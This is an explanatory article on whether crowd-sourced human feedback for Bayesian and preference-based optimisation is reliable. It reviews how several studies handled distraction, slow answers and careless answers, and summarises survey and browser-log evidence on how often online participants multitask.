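# How reliable is online crowd-sourced human feedback? Distraction, slow decisions and data quality

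## What is crowd-sourced feedback for optimisation?

Human-in-the-loop optimisation improves something by repeatedly asking people about it. A program shows a person one or more versions of a design, an image or a text, records the person's judgment, and uses it to choose what to show next. Researchers have tuned exoskeletons, haptic displays and design tools this way, according to *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (Liao, Belo and colleagues, 2025), which uses the method to fit a virtual-reality keyboard to each typist. The method suits goals that depend on personal preference. For example, no formula gives the beauty of a photograph, but most people can look at two prints and say which they like more. The feedback is crowd-sourced when the people come from a crowd platform, a website that recruits and pays them for short online tasks. They usually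 answer at home, where the researcher cannot see whether something, such as a television, is distracting them.

### The loop, with one photograph

Suppose a photograph can be adjusted with two sliders, brightness and contrast, each running from 0 to 1. A given person will like some combination best but cannot name it in advance. Trying every combination would take too long. With 21 positions per slider, two sliders give 441 versions of the photograph, and the six colour sliders in Koyama and Igarashi's *Computational Design with Crowds* (2018) would give more than 85 million.

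An optimiser, the algorithm that decides what to show, is designed to work with a few dozen questions or fewer. It starts with no information about this person, so it spreads its first settings over the whole range, from dark and flat to bright and harsh. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* by Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), this opening stage took four of at most twenty rounds.

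The optimiser then starts sending queries, each a single request for a judgment. Suppose two versions appear side by side, and the person clicks the left one (brightness 0.6, contrast 0.5) rather than the right one (0.9 and 0.8). The optimiser keeps an estimated utility for every setting, a number for how much the person likes it. After the click, it raises the estimate for the left setting and lowers the one for the right. It also shifts the estimates for settings close to each one in the same direction, because a photo at brightness 0.62 looks almost the same as one at 0.60. It then uses the revised estimates to pick the next pair, and repeats the process until the person is satisfied or the rounds run out.

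The first rounds are the least pleasant because the optimiser still has little information and the person has to look at poor versions. After that, progress can be quick. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) illustrates a session in which the Sequential Gallery system had twelve colour settings to adjust and the user had a satisfactory photo after four rounds, though this is one example chosen for display, not an average.

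### Bayesian optimisation

The loop usually uses Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best value of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to measure. Here the function is how much the person likes each option, and each measurement requires a human judgment. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) describe the two components of Bayesian optimisation in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*.

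One is a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process. For any setting, tried or untried, it estimates the utility and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is small near the settings that the person has judged and large far from them. How much an answer about one setting affects the estimate for another depends on their similarity, commonly calculated as exp(−d²/2θ²), where d is the distance between the two settings and θ is a width that the researcher chooses or fits to the data. With θ = 0.2, two photos that lie 0.1 apart on the brightness slider have a similarity of 0.88, so an answer about one counts almost fully for the other. At a distance of 0.6, the similarity is 0.01, and the answer has almost no effect.

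The other component is an acquisition rule, which scores the candidates for the next query. A widely used rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the current best, counting any outcome below the best as zero. Suppose the best photo so far has an estimated utility of 1.0. A close neighbour with an estimate of 1.1 and an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. A setting from an unexplored region, with an estimate of only 0.7 but an uncertainty of 1.0, scores 0.27, so the optimiser shows that one. A setting with an estimate of −1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores practically zero and is not shown unless later answers raise its score. The rule balances exploring unknown regions against exploiting good ones, and it skips regions that are uncertain but unpromising.

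### Ways of asking, and the Bradley-Terry model

In the simplest query, a person sees one photo and gives it a score. Koyama and Igarashi argue that this is a poor method because someone who has not seen the alternatives will give an almost random score.

People can choose between two options without using a scale or knowing what else is possible, but one click shows only which photo is better, not by how much. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) explains that in preferential Bayesian optimisation, the version of the method built for such choices, the acquisition rule partly makes up for this by selecting the most informative pair. Koyama and Igarashi still found pairs impractically slow, so they gave people a single slider with the best photo so far at one end and the most promising untried one at the other. People can also rank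 several photos at once. Ranking four gives six pairwise comparisons, but people have to look at each screen for longer.

To get from clicks to utilities, the optimiser needs a rule that links them. The best known is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options, and the difference between them is the preference strength. If photo A has a utility of 1.5 and photo B has 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of picking A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The person therefore picks A in about 73 of 100 such comparisons. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both utilities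 does not change the probability.

Under this model, a careful, honest person will sometimes contradict herself, mostly when two options are close, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also stresses. But the model does not account for people who cannot decide. According to *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025), most work on preferential optimisation assumes that people have a definite answer to every query, and a participant who is undecided must still choose an option.

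### The same answers in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots. Developers start with a model that can follow requests. People compare pairs of its responses, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores any response, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The photo optimiser may serve one person and stop after twenty answers, whereas RLHF pools the choices of many annotators into one reward model. Lambert describes companies buying the comparisons from data vendors in weekly batches, under contracts that might run for six weeks. The queries are often fixed in advance. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a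 finished set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which collects more during training. A careless answer in a finished set distorts the scores but cannot change which questions people get, whereas in the photo loop it also changes the later questions.

### How crowd platforms work

Prolific, a London company founded in 2014, is a typical platform. Participants mostly hear of it by word of mouth or through social media. An outside tool checks their identity, and they fill in a profile that researchers can search with more than 300 filters. A participant sees a study's description, reward, expected length and permitted devices, then decides whether to take it. The study usually opens in a separate browser window, on a site the researcher has chosen. The researcher then reviews the submission and approves it, which triggers payment, or in some cases rejects it. The minimum reward is £6 ($8) an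 hour and the recommended reward is £9 ($12), so a ten-minute photo study at the recommended rate pays £1.50.

Much of the older research relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). It opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) by Kauffman, a former worker. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). People who posted tasks set the pay, and Amazon charged them an additional fee of 20%, or 40% for tasks with ten or more assignments (Amazon, *Pricing*). They could also filter workers by country, number of tasks completed and share of past work approved (Amazon, *Selecting eligible workers*).

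Approval rates give people a reason to be careful, but only where a researcher can tell careful work from careless work, as with questions that have a right answer. Researchers can't do this when they ask which photo looks better. The incentives can also backfire. Participants typically earn a fixed sum however long they take, and Sauter, Draschkow and Mack (2020), in *Building, Hosting and Recruiting*, blame this for people racing through a study without following the instructions. Setting a minimum response time may not solve this, because workers report in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) that such minimums often make them wait and do other things until the time is up.

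In each of 15 rounds, Koyama and Igarashi's photo system posted the same slider task seven times at $0.05 apiece, waited for at least five answers and took the median position. One finished photo cost $5.25, and a set of examples took an average of 68 minutes each. Other crowd workers preferred these examples to the automatic corrections of two commercial photo editors. Taking the median protects against a few careless answers per round, but Koyama and Igarashi state that they assume the crowd shares one general taste, with individuals scattered around it. If people instead fall into groups with different tastes, the median position may please nobody.

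### What the laboratory holds fixed

In a laboratory the researcher picks the room, keeps it quiet, provides one screen and one computer, prevents interruptions and stays nearby to supervise. Online, all six are largely up to the participant:

- **Room.** Sunlight on a display washes out the dark parts of a photo.
- **Noise.** Music or conversation competes with the task for attention.
- **Screen.** Two people with different brightness settings answer the same query about what are, in effect, two different pictures.
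- **Device.** A phone shrinks the differences between two versions. It may also register clicks a little late, though this hardly matters for a choice that takes seconds: Sauter and colleagues cite a comparison in which online recordings added 87 milliseconds.
- **Interruptions.** A doorbell can ring in the middle of a query, and the response time, which runs from the appearance of the query to the recorded answer, keeps counting.
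- **Supervision.** Nobody is there to clear up a misunderstanding, notice guessing or discourage people from leaving. Sauter and colleagues put dropout at up to 69% in some online studies.

A researcher can regain some control, for instance by admitting only participants who use desktop computers, but cannot control the room or what happens in it.

### Attentive, consistent, true

An answer is attentive if the person looked at the options and based the choice on them. It is consistent if the same person would answer the same query the same way again. It is true if it matches what the person wants, which in the photograph example is the version she would keep. These properties often occur together, but an answer can lack any one of them and still have the other two.

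Inconsistent choices are weak evidence of carelessness, because someone who carefully compares two nearly equal photos may still choose differently the next time. At a preference strength of 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model gives only a 55% chance of picking the better one. Tastes can also shift during a session, and Lambert notes that reward models leave out this drift.

The reverse case is a participant who clicks the left photo every time without looking. He will repeat his answer whenever the same pair appears in the same positions, but each click is a lapse, an answer given without regard to the options. Distraction, meaning attention drawn from the task by something else, does not always cause a lapse. A person half-watching a film may glance up, see that one photo is far too dark, and click the one she would have chosen anyway.

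Truth is the hardest of the three to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators who compare chatbot responses may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. They can do so consistently and while paying attention. Similarly, in the photograph example, a participant with a dim screen looks closely at each pair and prefers the brighter photo, which she would find glaring on a brighter screen. Asking her again on the same screen would not expose the error, because she would make the same choice.

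## How have online optimisation studies dealt with uncontrolled conditions?

Researchers who run an optimiser online try to limit the damage from distraction by excluding some participants, cutting off tasks that run too long, asking the same question twice or combining several people's answers. How well these methods work depends partly on what the study measures. A phone call in the middle of a query ruins the response time but may not change which of two photos the participant chooses. Excluding an answer after the session doesn't protect the later queries, because the optimiser has already used that answer to choose them.

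### A minimum time but no maximum

Ou and colleagues, who wrote their study in 2022 and published it in October 2026, compared six ways of asking for feedback. Half of the participants they analysed judged summaries of news articles, and half the colours of photos. The optimiser adjusted four settings of the text generator or five colour settings. Each person used one interface. The simplest was a slider for rating a single result. The others were a choice between two results, several sliders on one screen, a ranking without ties, a ranking with ties, and a ranking that also recorded how far apart the results were. Everyone worked through three articles or three photos, with at most 20 rounds for each, or 60 queries in total. Pay ranged from £3 to £9 depending on the version, at a rate of £9 an hour, which implies typical sessions of 20 minutes to an hour, long enough for a message or a visitor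 to interrupt.

Every screen offered an "I don't know" option, so undecided people did not have to guess. In the choice and ranking versions, the optimiser ignored both these answers and ties.

Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people on Prolific and analysed 360. They kept participants who had an approval rate of 95%, had completed the study only once, and gave demographic details that matched their platform profile. Stated and registered ages, for example, could differ by no more than five years. Based on a pilot study, they also required participants to spend more than 3 seconds on each round with text, or more than 1 second on each round with photos.

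The 275 people left out of the analysis are 43% of the total, but Ou and colleagues do not report how many failed each rule. The 43% is a poor estimate of how many people were careless, since someone who took part twice may have paid attention both times. The analysed sample also has exactly 30 people in each of its twelve groups. If the researchers dropped extra people from groups that had grown beyond 30, some of the 275 had passed every filter.

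The time limits are lenient for any single answer. At about four words a second, a person can read only twelve words in 3 seconds, and the same limit applied whether the screen showed one summary or several. But the limits may be strict over a whole session. Taken literally, the rule removes a participant for one fast round out of as many as 60. If a careful person has a 1% chance of answering too fast in any round, she has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 60. People who rated single results also went through more rounds than those who chose between two, so they had more chances to fail.

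Decision time had no upper limit, even though it was one of the main outcomes. The clock started when the options appeared and stopped at the participant's last interaction with the screen. If a participant reads two summaries for 10 seconds, answers a message for 40 seconds, looks at the summaries again for 5 seconds and clicks, the recorded decision time is 55 seconds, of which 15 went to the decision. If the participant is in another browser tab when the options appear, the time before they see them also counts. The recorded time excludes the wait while the system prepares new options and any pause after the last interaction. If the click that submits an answer does not count as an interaction, time spent on a call between setting the slider and submitting is also excluded.

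A participant who left for ten minutes could therefore pass every filter and add ten minutes to the data. Ou and colleagues list slow decisions caused by external distraction among the study's limitations. They also point out that decision times may change if the system keeps showing the current best result, which people have already seen.

Some of their statistical tests reduce the influence of extreme values. A test based on ranks uses only the order of the times, so the longest answer has the same effect whether it took two minutes or ten. But ranks cannot fully correct for interruptions that affect one interface more than another. If interruptions occur once every ten minutes on average, they will affect about 3% of screens that take 20 seconds and almost 10% of screens that take a minute, making the slower interface look even slower than it is.

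The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on several results, including whether ranking photos took more time per photo than choosing between two. Both show that using several sliders took longer per round than using one, for text and for photos. Both also show that rating one photo took longer than choosing between two, while the same comparison for summaries showed no significant difference. Distraction alone is unlikely to explain these differences in time, because people in all groups answered at home, but it may have changed their size.

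The number of rounds, another outcome, has a different weakness because a short session may mean either that the optimiser succeeded quickly or that the participant wanted to leave. From the fifth round on, participants could stop whenever they were satisfied. Because pay was fixed, impatient participants had a reason to say they were satisfied as soon as they were allowed to stop.

Each participant had a separate optimiser, so a careless participant's answers could not affect what other people saw. Excluding that participant removed their whole session.

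### When the optimiser minimises time

*Crowdsourcing Interface Feature Design with Bayesian Optimization* (Dudley, Jacques and Kristensson, 2019) was more exposed to interruptions because its optimiser worked directly from task completion time. The researchers chose time to avoid relying on subjective judgments. Participants searched a map of 20 hotels for the only one that matched a description, such as three stars and three beds. Moving the cursor near a hotel opened a small box with its details. The optimiser adjusted five properties of this box: how near the cursor had to be, how long the box took to appear, how long it took to disappear, its size and its opacity. Anyone who submitted the wrong hotel had to keep searching, so careless clicking was not an easy way to finish early.

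Dudley and colleagues opened their study to any MTurk worker and paid each participant $1 for about ten minutes of work. Each person did ten searches. The study ran in batches of 20 people, or 200 searches, and the optimiser used the results of earlier batches as well as the person's own earlier searches. For comparison, alternate participants saw randomly chosen designs instead. Each group had five batches, for 200 people in total.

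| Batch | Random designs: median time | Random designs: completed searches | Optimiser: median time | Optimiser: completed searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9 s | 165 of 200 | 30.8 s | 166 of 200 |
| 2 | 34.0 s | 175 of 200 | 21.5 s | 170 of 200 |
| 3 | 31.1 s | 161 of 200 | 20.5 s | 187 of 200 |
| 4 | 34.1 s | 172 of 200 | 21.3 s | 183 of 200 |
| 5 | 29.6 s | 165 of 200 | 26.1 s | 191 of 200 |

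In the first batch the optimiser had little data, and the two groups were about equally fast. By the third batch the median time in its group had fallen by a third. The alternation is the best safeguard in this study because both groups came from the same crowd over the same period. Interruptions should therefore have slowed both about equally, and are unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten seconds. Dudley and colleagues attribute the slower fifth batch to the optimiser testing regions of the design space where it had little data.

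Interruptions can still make a particular design look worse than it is. If someone needs 30 seconds to find the hotel and spends another 30 on a message, the optimiser uses the full 60 seconds to score the box. Dudley and colleagues assumed a typical time of 30 seconds and treated a doubling as roughly one standard deviation. On that scale, the message makes the design look one standard deviation worse, and a ten-minute absence would make it look more than four standard deviations worse.

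The program moved on to the next search automatically after 90 seconds. If the optimiser counted a search cut off this way as 90 seconds, the error from any one absence was limited to about 1.6 standard deviations. A timer on the screen may also have discouraged breaks. The stated purpose of the cut-off was to release people who could not finish, for example because the design was too poor.

Dudley and colleagues passed the timed-out searches to the optimiser but left them out of the reported medians. Passing them on makes sense because the optimiser would otherwise get no data on a design so bad that nobody finishes, and might keep showing it. However, a participant who leaves to answer the door produces the same record as an unusable design.

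Leaving out the searches that timed out makes the reported medians too low, since these were the slowest. The effect is larger where more searches timed out. In the fifth batch, 35 searches timed out with random designs and 9 with the optimiser, so including them would have widened the gap in the optimiser's favour. The optimiser's group had more time-outs only in the second batch, 30 against 25. Overall, the reported medians probably understate the improvement.

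Dudley and colleagues then repeated the hotel search on phones, in a simple virtual-reality version with another 200 participants. The median search time for the optimiser's designs fell from 32.6 seconds to 24.5 by the fourth batch. The medians for random designs, which were not expected to improve, varied between 30.5 and 36.3 seconds. Their third test, an augmented-reality task with 60 participants, had no comparison group. Its median went from 30.7 seconds to 24.4 and then to 26.2. The initial fall of 6.3 seconds is only slightly larger than the variation between batches of random designs in the previous test, so on its own it is weak evidence. Completed searches also dropped from 178 in the first batch to 156 in the third, so the last median leaves out 44 of the slowest searches.

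Dudley and colleagues caution that, in all three tests, removing bad designs would lower the median time just as finding the best design would. For example, if a quarter of the designs hide the box before anyone can read it, an optimiser that stops showing them will speed people up, even if it cannot tell which of the others is best. Distraction makes this explanation more plausible, because an unusable design delays people by tens of seconds, which is detectable despite some interruptions, while two good designs may differ by a second or two. Dudley and colleagues argue that rejecting bad designs may be useful in itself. However, the comparison was with random designs, and they concede that even a naive designer would avoid some of those combinations.

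Participants' opinions would not necessarily have been a more reliable measure. After each search except the first, participants also rated the current design against the previous one. With random designs, there was no reason to expect improvement from one search to the next. Yet in one batch of the hotel study, 56% of these ratings were "better" or "much better" and only 19% were "worse" or "much worse". Dudley and colleagues suspect a bias towards the most recent experience, which a quiet room would not remove, and warn that such comparisons may be unreliable.

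### Asking the same question twice

The crowd-powered photo slider described earlier comes from *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama, Sato and colleagues, 2017). The optimiser used each worker's final slider position and ignored how long they took, so a worker who stops to answer the phone does no harm if she then returns and finishes properly. The greater risk is a lapse, such as moving the slider to an arbitrary position and submitting.

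Koyama and colleagues looked for such answers by giving every worker each task twice, with the ends of the slider reversed the second time. A worker who wanted the same photo both times had to move the handle to the mirror-image position. If the two answers, converted to the same direction, differed by more than 25% of the slider's length, the system ignored that worker's data.

The check catches people who drag the handle to the far right both times, because the ends are reversed the second time, but it misses people who put the handle in the middle both times. The handle started at a random position, so someone who never moved it would pass about 44% of the time, which is how often two random positions fall within 25% of each other.

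Even so, the check helps considerably when combined with the median of five answers. Suppose 20% of workers answer at random and all careful workers pass the check. It then reduces the share of random answers to about 10%. Random answers can move the median outside the range of the careful ones only if at least three of the five answers are random. The chance of that falls from about 6% per round to less than 1%.

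The check requires every worker to do the task twice, and it can also remove careful people when the photos along the slider look almost the same. Koyama and colleagues handled some of this uncertainty separately, by giving a round less weight when its accepted answers were widely spread. Their model used a scale factor of 0.01 × exp(50σ²), where σ² is the variance of the positions on a slider of length 1. The larger the factor, the less a round influences the estimated utilities. It is 0.01 when everyone agrees and about 0.9 when the standard deviation is 0.3. The same variance gives the same factor whether workers disagree because the photos are similar, their tastes differ or some of them are distracted.

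Very slow workers were mainly a practical problem, because the next round could not start without enough answers. Each round included two spare tasks, so the system did not have to wait for someone who took more than 30 minutes. This also makes the result depend more on people who answer quickly, including any who are quick because they are careless.

Koyama and colleagues also tested whether the procedure gives similar results when repeated, by optimising the same photo three times from different random starting points. The three versions became much more alike within four or five rounds and ended up similar, which would be unlikely if random answers had dominated. The test cannot rule out an error that most workers share, such as a preference that depends on typical screen settings.

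In another experiment, workers had to match a reference photo, so the right answer was known. The slider came closer to it than choices between two or four photos did. The consistency check was not equally strict in the three versions. Workers who chose between photos also saw each set twice, in opposite order, and Koyama and colleagues excluded those who contradicted themselves. A person choosing at random would pass this check half the time with two photos, a quarter of the time with four, and 44% of the time with the slider. These differences in strictness probably matter little, because the four-photo version had the strictest check and still did worse than the slider.

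This experiment also recorded task times, measured from when the page loaded to when the worker submitted, so they included reading the instructions, doing the task twice and any interruptions. Slider tasks took longer than the others, but less than twice as long. The published chart omits the longest times for lack of space, so it does not show how long the slowest workers took.

### Ratings over three days

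More recently, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ran an optimisation over several days in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*. They optimised the graphics that a self-driving car could show on its windscreen, such as its planned path or the predicted movements of pedestrians. Sixteen settings controlled which graphics appeared, their size and their transparency. The 74 participants, all in the United States, watched simulated rides on their own computers and rated the graphics for trust, perceived safety, mental effort and other qualities.

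On the first day, participants whose graphics came from an optimiser watched a 33-second ride 10 or 15 times and gave ratings each time. Others saw a design by experts, a design of their own or no graphics. Colley and colleagues then randomly assigned everyone who had seen graphics to one of two groups. For two more days, the optimiser updated the design once a day for one group, while the other group kept the first day's design. On each of these days, participants watched and rated one three-minute ride.

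In this set-up the length of the ride determines how long the graphics are on the screen, and participants cannot shorten it by clicking quickly. A pause before rating does not distort the result, since time is not an outcome. But a participant can look at her phone during the ride and still fill in the ratings afterwards. If she looks away for 20 seconds of a 33-second ride, she misses most of what she is supposed to judge.

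The first day followed the procedure of an earlier study by the same group, which included attention and comprehension checks and a webcam eye tracker. Colley and colleagues mention no exclusions based on any of these. For the daily comparisons, they say they included only people with complete records for all three days. This keeps the daily averages comparable, but it favours people willing to come back, who may be more conscientious than the average participant.

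Their stopping rule also has a weakness. The optimisation ended early if a participant gave the best possible rating on every measure, whether they were delighted or inattentive. Giving those ratings takes some reading, though, because the best rating is the lowest number for mental effort but the highest for trust. Someone who clicks the right-hand end of every scale would not trigger the rule.

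Participants whose design kept changing gave it better ratings. Its usefulness averaged 6.29 on a seven-point scale, against 4.93 for the unchanged design, and the gap grew over the three days. Random assignment makes it unlikely that noisier homes in one group explain the difference, but boredom is harder to rule out. People in the other group saw the same graphics each day, and their usefulness ratings fell, perhaps partly because they paid less attention. Colley and colleagues attribute part of the gains to novelty and repeated exposure. For trust and predictability, the change in the gap over the days was not statistically significant.

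Colley and colleagues also identify fatigue and inaccurate feedback as drawbacks of asking people so often, and suggest adding passive signals such as heart rate or how people use the system. They measured several qualities, including mental effort and usefulness, with only one question each, so they could not check a doubtful answer against a second one. Some participants' design settings were not fully recorded, so Colley and colleagues treat their analysis of how the designs changed as preliminary.

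### The controls compared

| Study | What it measured | Control on careless answers | Control on slow answers | When exclusion took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Decision time, number of rounds, ratings and rankings | Minimum of 3 s (text) or 1 s (photos) per round | None | After the session |
| Dudley and colleagues | Time to find a hotel | Wrong answers did not end the search | Cut-off at 90 s | Never for the optimiser; time-outs left out of the medians |
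| Koyama and colleagues | Slider position | Same task twice, ends reversed | Two spare tasks per round | Before the optimiser used the answer |
| Colley and colleagues | Ratings after a simulated ride | Fixed viewing time; attention checks in the first-day procedure | None reported | After the third day, for incomplete records |

Koyama and colleagues could reject answers early because their workers were interchangeable. When the goal is a photo that the crowd likes, a worker who fails the check can be replaced by another for five cents. When a design is fitted to one person, nobody else can answer for her. Discarding her answer means asking her again, which lengthens the session and gives her more time to become tired or distracted. This may be why the two studies that fitted designs to individuals, Ou's and Colley's, excluded data only afterwards.

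Dudley and colleagues could more easily reject answers early, because their optimiser learned from many people. But they could not tell which of the 90-second searches came from a bad design and which from a person who had left. Repeating the same search with someone else would have helped, because a second time-out would suggest a problem with the design, while a quick success would suggest that the first participant's circumstances had caused the delay. A browser log showing whether the person had left the study tab might also have helped. None of the four papers reports how often participants were distracted.

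## How often are online participants distracted?

About four in ten online participants say afterwards that they did something else during a study, though the share varies widely between studies. Browser logs show that people leave the study tab every few minutes on average, typically for less than half a minute. Both kinds of evidence mainly capture activities that people choose to do, so they can miss interruptions that are just as distracting, such as a barking dog.

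### What participants report

The largest estimate comes from Drody, Pereira and Smilek (2023). *A desire for distraction* pooled 16 online studies with 2,972 people. All 16 studies came from the researchers' own laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Most participants watched videos or did repetitive tests of attention and memory. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had been doing anything else. In the pooled estimate, 38% said they had, with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 50%.

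Rates in individual studies ranged from 9% to 85%, and chance explains very little of that spread. Drody and colleagues estimate a variance between studies equivalent to a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so 38% is a poor forecast for any particular study. They could not explain the differences. The rate was 38% for watching videos and 37% for the n-back, a memory test in which people compare each item with an earlier one. It was 47% in studies of up to half an hour and 38% in those lasting 45 minutes to an hour.

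Students reported more multitasking than paid MTurk workers, 44% compared with 25%. The difference was not statistically significant, but only five of the studies used MTurk, and the interval for those five ran from 6% to 45%. The data are compatible with equal rates or with students multitasking far more. Workers may also have had more reason to hide multitasking, although some MTurk studies promised to pay them whatever they answered.

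Most of the studies asked a yes-or-no question, so a person who glanced at one message counts the same as one who watched television throughout. Several questions gave listening to music as an example of doing something else. The 38% is therefore the share of people who did anything else at all, not the share of time they spent or answers they gave while doing it.

Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, surveyed 848 MTurk workers, 84 people from a university campus and 98 from the wider Chicago community. Half of each group estimated how much of their own study time they spent on various behaviours. The other half estimated this for the average participant, because people may be franker about others than about themselves.

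| Average estimated share of study time | MTurk (online) | Campus (laboratory) | Community (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking, own behaviour | 21% | 2% | 8.5% |
| Multitasking, other people's behaviour | 41% | 11% | 28% |
| Leaving the study page and returning later, own behaviour | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Taking part while sleepy, own behaviour | 12% | 32% | 11% |
| Answering without really thinking, own behaviour | 9% | 16% | 7% |

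People chose from ranges such as 21–30%, and Necka and colleagues recorded each answer as the bottom of its range, so the true averages could be up to ten points higher. The estimates for other people are not necessarily closer to the truth. The MTurk workers in the survey had completed at least 1,000 tasks with 95% approval, and they may have assumed, perhaps correctly, that the average worker was less careful.

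The gap between 21% and 2% may be due to the setting, so it does not show that MTurk workers are more distractible. They answered about studies done online, while the campus and community groups answered about studies done in a physical laboratory, where it is harder to turn on a television.

### Prolific and MTurk

In *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, Albert and Smilek (2023) gave the same 25-minute attention task to 80 people from each platform. Everyone took part online, so the setting was roughly constant. Four shapes appeared in a grid for about a second and a half. After several such grids, one shape appeared alone, and the participant had to press the key for its last position. At the end, Albert and Smilek asked about multitasking and promised not to penalise anyone for the answer.

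The odds of reporting multitasking with media, such as music, a phone or another browser tab, were 19.8 times as high for MTurk workers as for Prolific participants. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so if 4% of Prolific participants had reported multitasking, the ratio would imply about 45% on MTurk, rather than 79%. The interval was wide, from 5.7 to 68, mainly because so few Prolific participants reported multitasking. MTurk workers also did much worse on the task, so the difference is unlikely to be due only to a greater willingness to admit multitasking.

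Eight months later, Albert and Smilek repeated the experiment, but required MTurk workers to have completed more than 1,000 tasks instead of more than 100, and paid them $8.40 instead of $6.25. The gap in accuracy shrank considerably, and the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often their minds wandered. The odds ratio for multitasking fell to 5.3, but that drop could be due to chance. Because pay and recruitment changed together, it is unclear which of them helped.

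The average time between accepting and submitting the study barely changed between the two experiments. It was 44 minutes in both on Prolific, and 70 minutes in the first and 68 in the second on MTurk. Some of the extra time may have passed before people started, since workers can accept a task and leave it in a queue, but it would still have been a serious problem for a researcher who used total duration as an outcome.

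Albert and Smilek suggest that Prolific's payment rules may explain the remaining difference. Prolific lets researchers refuse payment to people who fail attention checks (items with a known correct answer), whereas MTurk's policies did not mention inattention as a reason to refuse payment. Prolific's rule could make participants concentrate, or deter people who can't. It could also make participants less willing to admit to multitasking. MTurk has since closed, and it is doubtful whether its rates apply to the platforms that remain.

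### Do demanding tasks hold attention better?

A task that requires a response every second or two gives participants less opportunity to use a phone than a questionnaire does. Rogojina, Kantner and Gentile (2025), in *The importance of time perspective in media multitasking behavior*, gave students both. In the timed task, students saw arrows and had half a second to press the matching key, unless a red ring around the arrow meant they should not respond.

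Even in a laboratory, 46% of 381 students said they had multitasked during the questionnaire, and 17% said they had during the timed task. Among 487 students who took part on their own devices, the rates were 55% and 20%. The two samples came from different universities, so the differences may not be due only to the setting.

Task length alone could explain the whole drop in multitasking from 46% to 17%, so the drop is not strong evidence that demanding tasks hold attention. The questionnaire took about 38 minutes and the timed task only 11. If people were equally likely to start multitasking in any minute of either, and 46% did so within 38 minutes, about 16% would do so within 11. The same calculation for the online sample gives 21%, close to the 20% who reported multitasking.

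In the laboratory sample, 16% of all students listened to music or other audio during the questionnaire and 13% did so during the timed task. The share doing other activities fell from about 29% to about 3%. On the same assumption, the task's shorter duration would have reduced that share only to about 10%. Students seem to have kept listening during the task but stopped most other activities, which fits the common finding, cited by Drody and colleagues, that a second visual task interferes with a visual task more than sound does.

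### What browser logs record

Unlike self-reports, browser logs don't depend on participants' memory, honesty or definition of multitasking, but they only capture what happens in the browser. Gould, Cox and Brumby (2013) recorded every time the study window lost focus while 22 people from a university's online participant pool copied values from mock prescriptions into a form. They told participants that it was essential not to leave the experiment and that anyone who did would earn less, although everyone actually received the same £7.

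Thirteen of the 22 participants left the task at least once during its main part, which took 32 minutes on average. The median number of switches was 6, but a few people switched very often, one of them 86 times, which raised the mean to 12. An average absence lasted 16 seconds, so someone who switched 12 times would have been away for about three minutes, or a tenth of the session. Gould and colleagues were surprised that the threat to their participants' pay had so little effect, but they had no comparison group without the warning, so it may have prevented some switching.

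*Monotasking or multitasking* (Lascau, Gould and colleagues, 2019) provides a firmer estimate, based on 303 participants. They were experienced MTurk workers, each with at least 10,000 completed tasks, filling in a questionnaire that took about half an hour. They left the tab 7.5 times on average (median 5), for a mean of 28 seconds each time. More than three-quarters of the absences were shorter than 28 seconds, but the longest lasted eleven and a half minutes. In total, the average worker was away for about three and a half minutes, or 12% of the half hour. The true rate of distraction was probably a little higher, because these figures exclude 14 people whose answers badly contradicted each other.

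The log recorded at least one switch away from the task for all but 12 of the 303 participants, or about 96%. That is far more than the 38% who said they multitasked in the pooled self-reports. The people and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that few participants would call a ten-second look at another tab multitasking. Some may also have switched to look something up for a question. This much switching is not unusual for people at a computer. Lascau and colleagues cite a study in which office workers changed windows 37 times an hour, more than twice the rate of the workers in their own study.

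Logs also miss many distractions that occur while the study window stays active, such as a phone, a television or a conversation. One worker in the same study kept a fifth of the screen for a program that listed new tasks, and could read it without leaving the questionnaire.

### Reducing the switching

Gould, Cox and Brumby studied this again in 2016. According to a summary by Lascau and colleagues, MTurk workers switched activities every five minutes on average and were willing to switch in the middle of a task. There were signs that more frequent switching was associated with worse performance.

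The 2016 study also tested software that detected when workers were multitasking and encouraged them to stay focused. This reduced how often they switched tasks. Workers who stayed on task had nothing extra to do, whereas an attention check takes up everyone's time, including that of the careful majority.

Its timing may be part of the reason. Workers can easily forget or disbelieve a warning at the start of a study, while a response straight after a switch shows them that the researcher can detect it. Knowing this would also give a worker who wants a break a reason to pick up a phone instead, which the software cannot detect. A fall in recorded switches may therefore overstate the fall in distraction.

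### Why people multitask

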